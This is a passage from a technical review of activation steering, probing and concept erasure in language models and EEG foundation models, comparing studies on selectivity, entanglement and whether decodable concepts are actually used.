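A network's later layers can undo a change, amplify it or combine it with other information. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had the language model Llama-3.1-8B read short stories and rate, after each sentence, how happy, sad or angry the story was. When they steered a single layer with a probe's weights, later layers cancelled the effect, but steering seven layers at once overcame this. Difference-of-means vectors worked in a single layer, perhaps because they resemble changes that occur naturally, which probe weights don't have to.

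The EEG study probes the clamped activations themselves, so later layers can't explain why age and abnormality collapsed together in LaBraM. For the same reason, the study can't detect side effects that arise in later layers. An intervention that spares abnormality in SleepFM's second layer could still damage it in the third. Off-target probes at the steered layer and every layer after it could detect such effects.

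### A controlled test in language models

Mueller and colleagues generated their own sentences, so they could choose how strongly concepts were correlated, which researchers can't do with age and disease in clinical data. Their experiment, presented in its final form at ACL in July 2026, is the most thorough test so far of how steering one known concept affects others.

The researchers used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. Voice and tense have two values each, sentiment has three (positive, neutral and negative) and domain has four (news, science, fantasy and other). The two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, stayed fixed. The researchers varied the correlation between sentiment and domain from 0 to 1 in the data for training SAEs and probes by oversampling positive sentences about science. The test sentences had no such correlation.

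The first test measured how well each method identified the concepts, using the SAE feature that correlated best with each label. Probes did better than any SAE up to a correlation of 0.9 between concepts, but their performance, like that of a type of SAE called SpADE, held steady only up to 0.5 and then fell. Sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs), which learn from the differences between pairs of activations, held steady even at a correlation of 1.

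Most SAE features predicted only one concept, although most concepts were spread over several features. With most types of SAE, adding more features to a probe helped little after about the first ten. The researchers therefore expected steering to be selective. If steering failed, they expected it to move the target concept too little rather than move other concepts too much.

To steer a concept, they set its best feature to five times the highest strength it had reached in training. They used probes on the model's last layer to measure how the log-odds of every concept changed. (If a concept has probability p, its log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)).) They also added back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so that reconstruction errors couldn't cause the changes.

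Two scores summarize the results. *Selectivity*, introduced earlier, divides a feature's effect on its own concept by its summed effects on unrelated ones. *Independence* belongs to a concept, and divides the same target effect by the summed effects that the other concepts' features have on it. These invented changes in log-odds show the difference:

| Steered feature | Tense | Sentiment | Domain |
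|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sentiment | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Domain | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The tense feature has a selectivity of 3/(0.5 + 0.5) = 3, because steering it hardly affects the other two features. Its independence is only 3/(2 + 4) = 0.5, because steering the other two features changes tense. High selectivity is needed to change tense alone, but keeping tense stable while steering other features requires high independence.

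The real averages were low for most SAEs:

| Type of SAE | Correlation in training | Selectivity, Pythia | Selectivity, Gemma | Independence, Pythia | Independence, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
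| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.72 |

With ReLU SAEs, the common design that penalizes nonzero strengths, the target effect was about a quarter to a third of the summed side effects. TopK SAEs, the type in the EEG study, had higher selectivity, but it still averaged below 1. The best single features were well above average, reaching up to 1.29, so at least some concepts were close to selectively steerable.

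The target can move more than the other concepts do on average and still have a selectivity below 1, because the score divides the target effect by the sum of the side effects. That sum seems to cover every value of the three unrelated concepts, which makes seven to nine terms. With eight terms, a selectivity of 0.29 corresponds to an average side effect of about 43% of the target effect, and 0.84 to about 15%. Adding more off-target concepts would lower the score, so it isn't comparable between studies with different lists of concepts.

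Correlated training data can't be the main cause of entanglement, since selectivity was already low at a correlation of 0.1 and didn't consistently fall at 0.9. The language models, though, learned from ordinary text, where these concepts may well be correlated. Entanglement doesn't require later layers either. The researchers trained the SSAEs on the last layer, where they also placed the probes, and the SSAEs still averaged only 0.29 to 0.50.

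Poor sparsity may also be a cause. In Pythia, nearly half of the ReLU features were active at a time, compared with about 2% of the TopK features. But only about 1% of the SSAE features were active, and the SSAEs scored no higher than the ReLU SAEs at a correlation of 0.1. This leaves overlapping directions and split concepts as the most likely causes. The researchers steered one feature at a time, so their results can't distinguish between these two.

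### Additive effects are not independent effects

Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once. They call two features *disjoint* if the joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects. For example, if one feature raises the log-odds of past tense by 2 and another raises them by 1, steering both should raise them by 3 if the features are disjoint. The sums closely predicted the actual joint effects, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00. At 0.98, the typical error is about 14% of the spread in the effects.

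It may seem odd that features can have so many side effects and yet not interact. Suppose we steer a tense feature by x and a sentiment feature by y. The tense feature changes only the first number in the activation, and the sentiment feature changes only the second, so the two occupy completely separate spaces. The rest of the network might respond like this:

change in tense = 2x + y + γxy

change in sentiment = x + 3y + δxy

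Disjointness means that γ and δ are zero, whereas selective steering means that the y in the first line and the x in the second are zero. The near-perfect R² supports only disjointness. Both features can still disturb both concepts because the later layers read each concept from both numbers.

The reverse can also happen. If the y and the x were missing but γ and δ were not zero, each feature would be perfectly selective on its own, and side effects would appear only when someone steered both. So finding two concepts in separate directions or separate parts of a network doesn't show that we can change them separately; to show that, we have to steer and measure both outcomes.

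We can cancel additive side effects. With γ and δ at zero, setting x = 3 and y = −1 changes tense by 6 − 1 = 5 and sentiment by 3 − 3 = 0. This works only if we have measured every side effect that matters. The EEG study clamped the features for one concept at a time, so we don't know whether its side effects are additive.

### Which concepts interfere

If side effects follow from geometry, it should be possible to predict them. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested this on 300 SAE features in each of four language models. His starting point is the overlap formula extended to later layers. If adding α**d** steers one feature, a later feature j should change by approximately

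α **g**ⱼ · **d**

where **g**ⱼ is the direction to which feature j is most sensitive. A feature whose direction lies close to many others should therefore disturb more of them.

Duan computed simple statistics for each feature, such as how crowded its direction is and how strongly it points toward particular output words. He then steered each feature, counted how many later features changed noticeably, and used the statistics to predict that count. For features left out of the fitting, the predicted and actual counts had rank correlations of 0.56 in GPT-2-small, 0.61 in Pythia-70M, 0.38 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.63 in Llama-3.1-8B.

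Geometry alone did almost as well in GPT-2 (0.51) but very badly in Pythia (0.09), where the effect on output words was more informative. Geometric overlap between features therefore explains much of the interference in some models and little in others, so it may not explain the low selectivity that Mueller and colleagues found in Pythia.

The practical benefit was modest. Relative to their effect on the output, the features Duan predicted would be clean had side effects 26% smaller than the predicted messy ones in Llama, 13% smaller in GPT-2 and 4% smaller in Gemma. The difference in Pythia was not significant. He counted changes in SAE features rather than in labelled concepts, so a "clean" feature could still damage a concept that a user cares about.

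*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses a related check for the model's output. The check multiplies the steering direction by the matrix that turns a final activation into scores for the possible next words. Steering should make the target word more likely if that word gets a high score, but the results are unpredictable if the high scores go to unrelated words.

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) argues that such predictions have a limit, because different mixtures of concepts can produce the same difference vector. For example, (1, 0.3) could be pure abnormality in one encoder and abnormality plus 0.3 of age in another. The paper proves, under its assumptions, that the vector alone isn't always enough to predict even whether steering will help the target more than it disturbs everything else. This doesn't contradict Duan's results,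 because he also used information about the rest of the network and predicted averages rather than certainties.

Steering's side effects also seem to depend on how the concepts are related in meaning. When Bigelow and colleagues steered Llama toward sadness, its ratings of anger rose and its ratings of happiness fell. They mapped six emotions by how the model had rated them across many stories, and an emotion's distance from the steered one predicted how much its rating would change. The correlation was 0.65 for emotions and 0.42 for story genres. The correlations may arise partly because both the map and the side effects come from the model's own ratings.

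Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, tried a very different intervention on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a language model built partly from small subnetworks called experts. In each layer, the model sends every word to only eight of 128 experts. The researchers found which experts usually handle words about a topic and pushed the model to use them. They didn't edit the activations directly, so any effect came from which experts the model used and how much weight it gave them.

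The intervention was specific for some topics and not for others. The religion experts raised the log-odds of religion words by 2.59, more than those of any other topic, and the money experts likewise had their largest effect on money words. But the nature experts raised the log-odds of religion words by 1.67 and lowered those of nature words by 0.40. The law experts also raised the log-odds of religion words more than those of law words, by 0.70 compared with 0.55.

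Topics that shared more experts didn't affect each other more when steered. This fits Mueller and colleagues' finding that separate components can have shared effects. Religion words may simply be easy to make more likely in this model, which would make them a side effect of many interventions. Even the successful interventions had little effect on the text the model wrote, so these results concern small changes in word probabilities.

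### When entanglement reflects the world

Some side effects of steering may be correct. A story that becomes sadder usually becomes less happy too, so a model's happiness rating should usually fall as its sadness rating rises. In the experiment by Bigelow and colleagues, distances between emotions in the model's map correlated at 0.93 with distances calculated from people's ratings of emotion words. The interference between emotions therefore partly reflects what the words mean to people.

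However, meaning doesn't explain all of the interference. The researchers also steered a set of concepts chosen to be unrelated. These should have been easy to change one at a time if interference came only from meaning, but steering had weaker effects on the target and stronger side effects than with emotions and genres.

For EEGs, we can judge which side effects of steering are reasonable by considering what would happen to the patient. Curing a disease doesn't make anyone younger, so steering abnormality should leave age unchanged. Growing older raises the risk of many diseases, so steering a recording toward old age could reasonably raise the abnormality reading a little. If age and abnormality are correlated only because one hospital happened to test older patients, steering either one should not change the other.

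Whether age should change along with the disease also depends on the purpose. A doctor who wants to know how this patient's EEG would look without the disease needs age to stay fixed, so needs a direction from balanced data. A researcher who wants a typical healthy recording from the same hospital may prefer to let age change too.

The definition of abnormality also depends on age. Slow activity is normal in an awake young child but can be a sign of disease in an adult, so a doctor has to know the patient's age to interpret it. Removing all information about age from a network, however carefully, may leave it unable to tell a healthy child from a sick adult.

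If LaBraM's fourth layer represents slow activity but hasn't yet combined it with other signs of age, the probes for age and abnormality may both depend on that activity, and clamping it would damage both. Researchers could test this by comparing recordings with equal amounts of slow activity. If the clamped features no longer predict age or abnormality in those recordings, the two concepts share a signal in the EEG itself, and a better steering method wouldn't separate them in that layer.

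## Concepts that are encoded but not used

Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues judged their interventions by what probes could still decode from the altered activation, not by how the rest of the network would have processed it. "Selectively steerable" therefore means they could remove one concept from a representation while sparing another. The network's diagnosis may not depend on the removed concept.

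In the made-up encoder from earlier, removing age from the activation lowered the reading along (1, 0) but left the reading along (0.8, −0.6) unchanged. Suppose a final layer uses one of these readings as its diagnosis score. The activations are the same whichever reading it uses, so every probe gives the same result, but the network uses age only if the score is the reading along (1, 0). To find out whether a network uses a concept, researchers have to change the concept and measure the output.

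### From amnesic probing to LEACE

Researchers who study language models were the first to encounter concepts that are encoded but not used. Hu and colleagues cite work from 2021 in which models encoded linguistic properties that their training task didn't require. In amnesic probing, published in final form the same year, Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical properties from BERT to test whether it used them. A probe's accuracy on a property was a poor guide to how much BERT needed it.

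Their method of removal was crude. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property, deleted the direction it used, and repeated this on what was left until no classifier worked. For one property, this deleted 738 of BERT's 768 directions.

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues replaced the loop with a formula called LEACE. A linear probe can use an activation to predict a concept only if the two covary, meaning that some number in the activation tends to rise or fall with the concept. LEACE sets every such covariance to zero in one step, and it changes the activations less than any other linear edit that does so.

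### An audit of 945 combinations

*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* applied erasure to EEG networks in May 2026. The researchers tested CSBrain, CBraMod and LaBraM on five tasks: detecting depression, detecting stress, staging sleep, detecting seizures, and sorting recordings by type of seizure-related activity. They froze the networks' weights and trained only a final linear layer for each task.

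The concepts were 63 signal features that EEG specialists already calculate by formula, such as the share of power in the alpha band, the ratio of theta to alpha, and the correlation between electrodes. Three networks, five tasks and 63 features give 945 combinations.

For each combination, the researchers fitted a linear regression at each of the network's 12 layers to predict the feature from the activation. To count as encoded, a feature needed an R² of at least 0.04 on validation data at its best layer. That R² also had to exceed the R² of probes trained on shuffled or random values by at least 0.01, and that of the second-best layer by at least 0.002. For features with several values, no single value could account for more than 90% of the total R².

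An R² of 0.04 corresponds to a correlation of 0.2, so this is a low threshold. The comparison with the second-best layer is odd, because a feature that two layers encode equally well would fail it. Of the 945 combinations, 847 passed, and some of the 98 that failed may be easy to read in several layers.

The researchers then erased each encoded feature at its best layer. Suppose the activation has two numbers that average (1, 1), and their covariances with alpha power are 3 and 4. The direction to erase is (3, 4), scaled to length 1, or (0.6, 0.8). A recording with the activation (3, 2) differs from the average by (2, 1), which has a reading of 2 along that direction. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (1.8, 0.4), which has the same reading as the average recording. In general,

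erased activation = **h** − UUᵀ(**h** − **μ**)

where **h** is the activation, **μ** is its average over the training data, and the columns of U are the directions that covary with the feature. Most features have six values per recording, such as the mean and maximum across electrodes, so the eraser removes up to six of 200 directions. The rest of the network then runs on the erased activation, and the researchers record how much its performance drops. They measure performance by AUROC, or by macro-F1 when there are more than two classes. Macro-F1 is a measure of accuracy that weights all classes equally.

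They also ran three control erasures. One removed random directions. Another shuffled the feature's values among the recordings before calculating the covariance, and the last replaced the values with random numbers. They called a feature *representation-causal* if it met four conditions:

- It was encoded on the validation data.
- The 95% confidence interval for the performance drop lay above zero on the test data.
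- The drop stayed significant after correcting for the 63 features tested.
- The drop was larger than the one from removing random directions.

Of the 945 combinations, 648 (68.6%) met all four criteria and 199 (21.1%) were *encoded-only*, meaning that a probe could read the feature but erasing it had no confirmed effect. So there was no good evidence that the network used nearly a quarter of the encoded features.

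The number of features used varied widely between networks and tasks. In stress detection, six of the 63 features were representation-causal in CSBrain, compared with 47 in CBraMod. In seizure detection, all 63 were representation-causal in LaBraM.

### Why a drop in performance doesn't prove use

In LaBraM, the typical drop in AUROC for seizure detection was between 0.021 and 0.030 for all six families of features, whether the researchers erased the power in a frequency band or the relations between electrodes. LaBraM may rely on all of these about equally, or the features may be so entangled that erasing any of them damages the same few things.

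Suppose an activation has two numbers, delta power and theta power, each scaled to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Their correlation is 0.6, and the network's output depends only on theta. An eraser for delta has to leave nothing that correlates with delta. It therefore can't keep theta as it is. The most it can keep is

theta − 0.6 × delta

which has a correlation of √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8 with theta. The output gets worse, and delta may count as representation-causal although the network never used it. The full LEACE formula has the same problem, because the damage comes from the correlation between the features and not from a clumsy eraser.

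One remedy is to erase only the part of delta that theta doesn't predict, which is delta − 0.6 × theta. In this example, that part covaries with the first number but not the second, so erasing it leaves theta and the output unchanged. Erasing the part of theta that delta doesn't predict would still damage the output, correctly showing that theta is the feature in use. But this remedy works only if someone has thought to measure theta.

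The researchers grouped features that correlated at 0.8 or more and counted each group once, which prevents double counting. Each family's total effect hardly changed. However, the grouping doesn't show which feature in a group the network uses, or whether a feature's effect really belongs to another family.

The clearest sign of unselective damage is that erasing any one of six features causes the same drop in macro-F1, 0.529, which is the largest in the audit. This happens in LaBraM on the task of sorting seizure-related activity. The features include the variability of slow waves, the relative power of the fast gamma band and the coupling between theta and gamma. LaBraM's macro-F1 on this task was 0.700 before erasure, so the drop leaves 0.171. A classifier that puts every recording in the same class scores about 0.167 on this three-class task if the classes are equally common. Erasing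 any of these features seems to have stopped LaBraM from telling the classes apart at all, much like the "wrecking ball" in the EEG steering study.

The audit's random control is a weak check for this kind of damage. Six random directions out of 200 hold 3% of the activations' variance on average. Directions that covary with a real feature tend to hold more, because directions with high variance also tend to have large covariances. Erasing them can therefore do more damage than erasing random ones, just by changing the activations more.

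The shuffled and random-number controls are fairer in this respect, since chance covariances are also largest where the activations vary most. The researchers recorded these controls but didn't require a feature to beat them. They also calculated their confidence intervals by resampling EEG segments rather than people, which can make the intervals too narrow.

The eraser itself adds to the problem. To save computation, the researchers simplified LEACE by ignoring how the numbers in an activation covary with each other. The full formula is

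LEACE(**h**) = **h** − Σ^½ VVᵀ Σ^−½ (**h** − **μ**)

where Σ is the covariance of the activations and the columns of V are the directions that covary with the feature once the activations have been rescaled by Σ^−½. The two erasers are the same if the numbers are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

The simplified eraser can remove much more than it needs to when the numbers in a representation are correlated. Suppose two numbers have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and only the first covaries with alpha power. The simplified eraser sets the first number to its average, which deletes all of its variation. LEACE replaces it with 0.9 times the second number (both measured from their averages), which keeps 81% of the variance and leaves no correlation with alpha power. If the diagnosis depends on what the two numbers share, the simplified eraser will make alpha power look more important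 than it is. The researchers therefore present their results as evidence about the simplified eraser, and note that both the probe and the eraser can only detect linear encoding.

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a similar case in a medical language model. Erasing a readable direction with LEACE lowered the model's accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, but steering along fixed directions didn't correct its mistakes. The paper interprets this as entanglement between the direction and the computation for the task. Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels after erasure and retrained its last stage, a check that would help to show how much of such a drop comes from losing the concept itself.

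### When erasing a concept has no effect

A network may use a feature even if erasing it doesn't reduce performance. The network may rely on a nonlinear trace of the feature that the eraser leaves, or it may compensate for the loss. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers disabled parts of a language model and later parts partly compensated, to a degree that varied with the input.

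Small samples could also hide real effects. The test set for detecting stress had only 192 segments. In CSBrain, the typical effect of erasing a feature was a slight improvement in five of the six families, which is probably noise, but a real effect of that size would be hard to tell from noise. "Encoded-only" is therefore best understood as "not shown to be used".

### How much the confirmed features explain

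The researchers also tested whether the features they had confirmed could do the network's job. For each network and task, they trained a simple classifier on the representation-causal features and another on the same quantity of random numbers. The *closure ratio* compares them:

closure = (score with confirmed features − score with random numbers) / (network's score − score with random numbers)

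For CSBrain on sleep staging, the scores were 0.741 with confirmed features, 0.191 with random numbers and 0.792 for the network itself. Closure is therefore 0.550/0.601, or 91.5%. Closure averaged 79.3% over all 15 network-task pairs, ranging from about 99% for depression to 56% for stress.

High closure shows that the features contain enough information for the task, but a network could reach the same score in another way. The choice of features also mattered little. On the depression task, a classifier given only the power in five frequency bands scored 0.981, compared with 0.984 to 0.989 for classifiers given the confirmed features. On both seizure tasks, the five bands scored higher than any of the three networks' confirmed features.

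The researchers report that replacing the confirmed features with the same number chosen at random from the 63 lowered closure by 0.05 to 0.15 in every case. But this can't be true of LaBraM on seizure detection, because all 63 features were confirmed there, so a random selection of 63 would be the same set. The remaining gap on the harder tasks is more informative because it suggests the networks also rely on something outside the list, or on combinations of features that a linear classifier can't use.

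### Reading a probe and reading the output

An intervention can change a probe's output a lot while barely changing the model's behavior. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured both effects in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model factual statements, instructed it to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly, and used an existing probe that predicts from the model's activations whether a statement is true.

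They ranked 16,384 SAE features in two ways. One ranking used each feature's alignment with the probe's weights, which is essentially how the EEG study chooses the features to clamp. The other used how much a tiny change in the feature would shift the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though chance would give fewer than one.

The researchers then removed features and counted how often the model's answer flipped:

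| Features removed | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| 16 near the top of both rankings | 13% |
| 54 near the top of both rankings | 27% |
| High in the probe ranking only | 6% |
| Random | 1% |

The probe's reading showed the opposite pattern. It shifted by 0.24, relative to its original size, when the researchers removed features from the probe ranking only, and by 0.05 when they removed features from both rankings. Anyone relying on the probe alone would have picked the wrong features as the most important.

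As expected, features chosen partly for their influence on the output changed it. The more useful result is that the 16 features best aligned with the probe flipped only 6.1% of answers. Tiwari and colleagues also chose 16 features by strength as well as alignment, and these flipped 17.6%. The experiment covers one model and one main probe, so the numbers may not carry over to EEG networks. But it gives a reason to doubt that the features that best erase a probe's reading of age are the ones that influence a diagnosis.

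Probing and intervention can also give different results about where a concept matters. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) examined Chameleon-7B, a text-and-image model. A probe on the full activation worked at every layer, but intervening on a single direction between vision and language had by far its clearest effect at layer 5. In a second model, BAGEL, a probe detected the concept in some layers, but intervening along one direction had no effect.

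### Features that detect and features that control

Similarly, some SAE features respond to a concept in the input, while others make the model produce it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov's *SAEs Are Good for Steering* scores each feature for both roles in two sizes of the language model Gemma 2.

Both scores start from the 20 words that a feature's direction would promote if it acted directly on the model's final word scores. Reading activations or directions as words this way is called the *logit lens*. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating words that are among those 20. For the output score, the researchers greatly strengthen the feature while the model reads the neutral phrase "In my experience," and measure how much more likely the 20 words become.

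One feature in layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 for the word "primary" and an output score of almost zero. Strengthening it did nothing at first, then made the model repeat the word "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81 for "hair". Strengthening it made the model write fluently about a girl whose hair was a mess.

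Few features scored high on both detection and control. Features in the first half of the layers tended to detect, and those in the last third tended to control. Features in between scored low on both. A researcher who picks features by what activates them may therefore choose good detectors that are useless for steering.

Arad and colleagues report that discarding features with low output scores improved steering two- to threefold on a public benchmark, but that figure compares their results with the benchmark's published scores. In their own runs, filtering raised the score less than twofold, from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. Asking the model for the concept in a prompt scored about 1.07.

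*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) supports the distinction but also complicates it. The paper found that choosing the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour is not the best way to steer that behaviour. Features whose directions resembled the probe's direction steered about as well as the top-ranked ones, which suggests that the concept was split across several features and the ranking missed some of the useful ones.

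*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reports features that a model clearly uses but that are unsuitable for steering. In one task, each prompt paired arbitrary trigger words with an arbitrary label, and Gemma-2-2B had to produce the right label. Removing nine of about 65,000 SAE features cut its accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other, similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average.

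The researchers also removed single features in many contexts and compared the changes in the model's word scores. The changes seldom pointed in a consistent direction. This makes sense for a feature that helps with copying, since it promotes whichever word has to be copied. The model needs such a feature, but strengthening it has no predictable result. In an EEG network, a feature that helps compare a rhythm with what is normal for the patient's age might behave similarly, raising the abnormality score for some patients and lowering it for others.

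Steering may even work where decoding fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied vectors that make a language model carry out a task, such as naming a country's capital. In 10 of 72 cases, adding the vector worked even though the answer couldn't be decoded from the model's intermediate layers with the logit lens. The reverse happened in only three cases. For capitals in one Llama model, steering succeeded 88% of the time, while the logit lens scored 0.056.

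"Not decodable" here means only that the logit lens, which uses the model's own final weights, did not find the answer; a trained probe might have found it. The result also seems to conflict with *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, which found that the logit lens strongly predicts successful steering. The two papers tested different kinds of vectors, which may explain the difference.

### Crossing the three questions

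A concept may or may not be readable, used and separately changeable, which gives eight combinations. The evidence for most of them is thin:

| Readable | Used | Separately changeable | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Abnormality in SleepFM's last layer, with age spared |
| Yes | Yes | No | Abnormality in REVE, with age as the off-target concept |
| Yes | No | Yes | Candidate: anti-seizure medication in LaBraM's last layer |
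| Yes | No | No | Open. Some of the 199 encoded-only combinations may belong here, but the audit didn't measure side effects on other features |
| No | Yes | Yes | Candidates: tasks that a vector can trigger but the logit lens can't find, if a trained probe also fails and other tasks are unaffected |
| No | Yes | No | Open |
| No | No | Yes | Untestable, because neither a probe nor the output would show a change |
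| No | No | No | Candidate: sex in the three EEG encoders, which is weakly readable and whose use is untested |

Abnormality counts as used because the networks' only output is an abnormality score. But nobody has shown that the features Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues clamped are the ones that determine this score.

The evidence that LaBraM encodes anti-seizure medication without using it is indirect. LaBraM's diagnosis is a weighted sum of its last layer's average activation, and the off-target probe for abnormality is a weighted sum too. Clamping the medication features left that probe largely unaffected, so it probably had little effect on the diagnosis either. Feeding the clamped activations to LaBraM's own final layer would settle this, but it would not rule out that an earlier layer had already used signs of medication to detect abnormality.

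Abnormality is also an awkward off-target concept for age. What counts as abnormal depends on the patient's age, so removing age *should* make a good network worse at recognizing abnormality, and age would then count as entangled under the EEG study's criteria. To tell this legitimate dependence from unwanted entanglement, researchers would need to use off-target concepts that the diagnosis doesn't depend on and measure the diagnosis separately.

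## How measurement choices change the verdict

The off-target concept is one of several choices that can change the verdict of a steering experiment:

| Choice | In the EEG study |
|---|---|
| Direction | Weights of a logistic regression |
| Features to clamp | Those whose directions align best with the concept direction |
| Layer | One at a time |
| Strength | The target group's averages, applied to a growing share of the features |
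| Readout | Two linear probes, fitted before clamping |
| Comparison | One off-target concept, and features in random order |

Success at a single setting is enough to show that researchers can change a concept without changing others, whereas a failure shows only that one setting didn't work. A verdict of "not steerable" therefore applies only to the method at first, and it applies to the model only as other reasonable methods fail too. Researchers can test this by keeping the model fixed, varying the method and seeing whether the verdict changes.

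### Direction

In the made-up encoder used as the example of entanglement, removing age along (0.6, 0.8) lowered the disease reading along (1, 0) from 2 to 0.8. Subtracting 2.5 × (0, 1) from the same activation, (2, 1), instead gives (2, −1.5), whose age reading is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0 and whose disease reading is still 2. For two fixed linear probes, such an edit exists unless their weights lie along the same line. The edit might zero the age probe's reading without removing age information, so a researcher would have to fit a new probe afterwards to check.

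The direction matters just as much in real models. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B toward 512 concepts in five classes, including fears, moods and personas. To find the direction for a fear of marriage, they gave the model prompts about general statements such as "Life is what you make of it". Half of the prompts began with an instruction to play someone who is afraid of marriage, and they looked for the direction that separated the two halves.

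A language model computes an activation for every token (a word or part of a word), so they had to choose a token. All the prompts ended with the same four tokens, which introduce the model's answer. The choice among these four had a huge effect on how many concepts they could steer:

| Token used to find the direction | Fears | Moods | Average of five classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of the four | 74.5% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
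| Second | 9.3% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
| Third, the choice in earlier work | 10.3% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Fourth | 12.1% | 96.9% | 39.9% |
| Chosen by attention in each layer | 72.7% | 99.0% | 78.2% |

Someone who used only the third token would conclude that the model's moods are steerable and its fears are not. With the first token, the two classes look about the same.

The last row uses attention, the mechanism through which a token takes in information from earlier tokens. In each layer, the researchers picked the token that attended most to the added instruction. They also replaced the yes-or-no labels with the amount of attention, because an instruction to fear snakes should matter more for a question about fears than for one about the color of the sky. The full method steered about 95% of the concepts.

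The earlier method would have classed over 200 of the successfully steered concepts as unsteerable. But steering counted as successful if the model's answers expressed the concept, so the experiment doesn't show that these concepts can be steered without side effects.

### Features

Steering with an SAE also requires choosing which features to steer. AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models, found that SAEs did worse than simple alternatives. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this was partly because the features had poor labels, which language models had written. To use labels from people instead, they took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their own posts, and looked for features whose activity predicted a tag such as "baseball". They discarded features with low output scores, the measure that Arad and colleagues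 introduced, and kept the 50 best matches from each forum.

They also chose the strength for each feature separately from 20 values, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all features. On several forums, the SAE features then scored about as well as LoRA, a light form of retraining, but still below prompting. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, so in this case features that reliably detected a topic could usually produce it too.

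Part of the gain may come from easier concepts, because prompting also scored higher with the new labels. But the gap between SAE features and prompting mostly closed on the rating for whether the text contained the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest also using their method on EEG data, which in the EEG study would mean ranking features by how well their activity predicts a patient's age group rather than by their alignment with a probe.

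Even an accurate label may describe only part of what a feature does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, examined a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that was most active when the model said it had no feelings because it was an AI. If the feature simply controlled such disclaimers, strengthening it should have produced more of them. The researchers steered it at five strengths while asking the model questions such as "Are you sentient?":

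| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Steering in either direction made disclaimers rarer. At +500, the model described itself as deep in contemplation, although only 12 of 96 answers were free of heavy repetition. A feature in Gemma-2-2B gave a cleaner result. At a moderate negative strength, disclaimers fell from 97% to 61% of answers, the share in which the model spoke as "we" rose from 6% to 100%, and the text stayed almost as fluent as before. A test at one strength would have missed this second effect. A screen of the 50 top-ranked features in Qwen found no other coherent example, so such switches may be rare or hard to detect.

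### Layer

A concept can be easy to change in one layer and hard to change in another. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) measured how well 35 language models separate seven concepts, such as sentiment and negation, at every layer. It defines separation as the distance between the average activations of two groups of texts, divided by the spread within the groups. Separation often peaked more than once, with an average of 2.2 regions per concept in each model. Where a concept had an early and a late peak, the directions at the two peaks had average cosine similarities of only 0.12 to 0.41, so a direction from one layer may work poorly in another.

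Henry wrongly predicted that removing a concept's direction would work best in the middle of the region where the concept forms. In Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT, the direction persisted through the later layers, and removing it had about the same effect at each of them. He calls this *redundant encoding*. In Qwen and Gemma, the choice of layer mattered more.

A failure in one layer is a reasonable guide to the others if the network encodes concepts redundantly, but otherwise it may apply only to that layer. SleepFM seems closer to the second case, because age was selectively steerable in only two of its three layers.

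Henry's evidence has limits, several of which he points out. The redundant models are also the older ones, so something else about their design might explain the difference. He measured the distance between groups of activations rather than the models' behavior, and a small test on next-word predictions found no advantage for the layers where separation peaked. Removing the direction between two group averages closes the gap between them in that layer by definition, so only the effect on later layers is informative.

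One result shows that an intervention can fail because of the method used. Removing a single direction from Gemma-2 had only a weak effect on several concepts, but *activation patching*, which replaces an activation with one from a different input, recovered them almost completely. The model could therefore be changed, but removing one direction wasn't enough. Patching also replaces everything else in the activation, so this result doesn't show that the concepts are selectively steerable.

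### Strength

When researchers add a multiple of a concept direction to an activation, they often report the multiple in raw units. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, show that these units aren't comparable between models. In the Qwen3 models they examined, the raw concept direction ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 times the length of the activation, so the same multiple was more than twice as strong in one model as in another.

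They instead set the strength as a fraction c of the activation's length:

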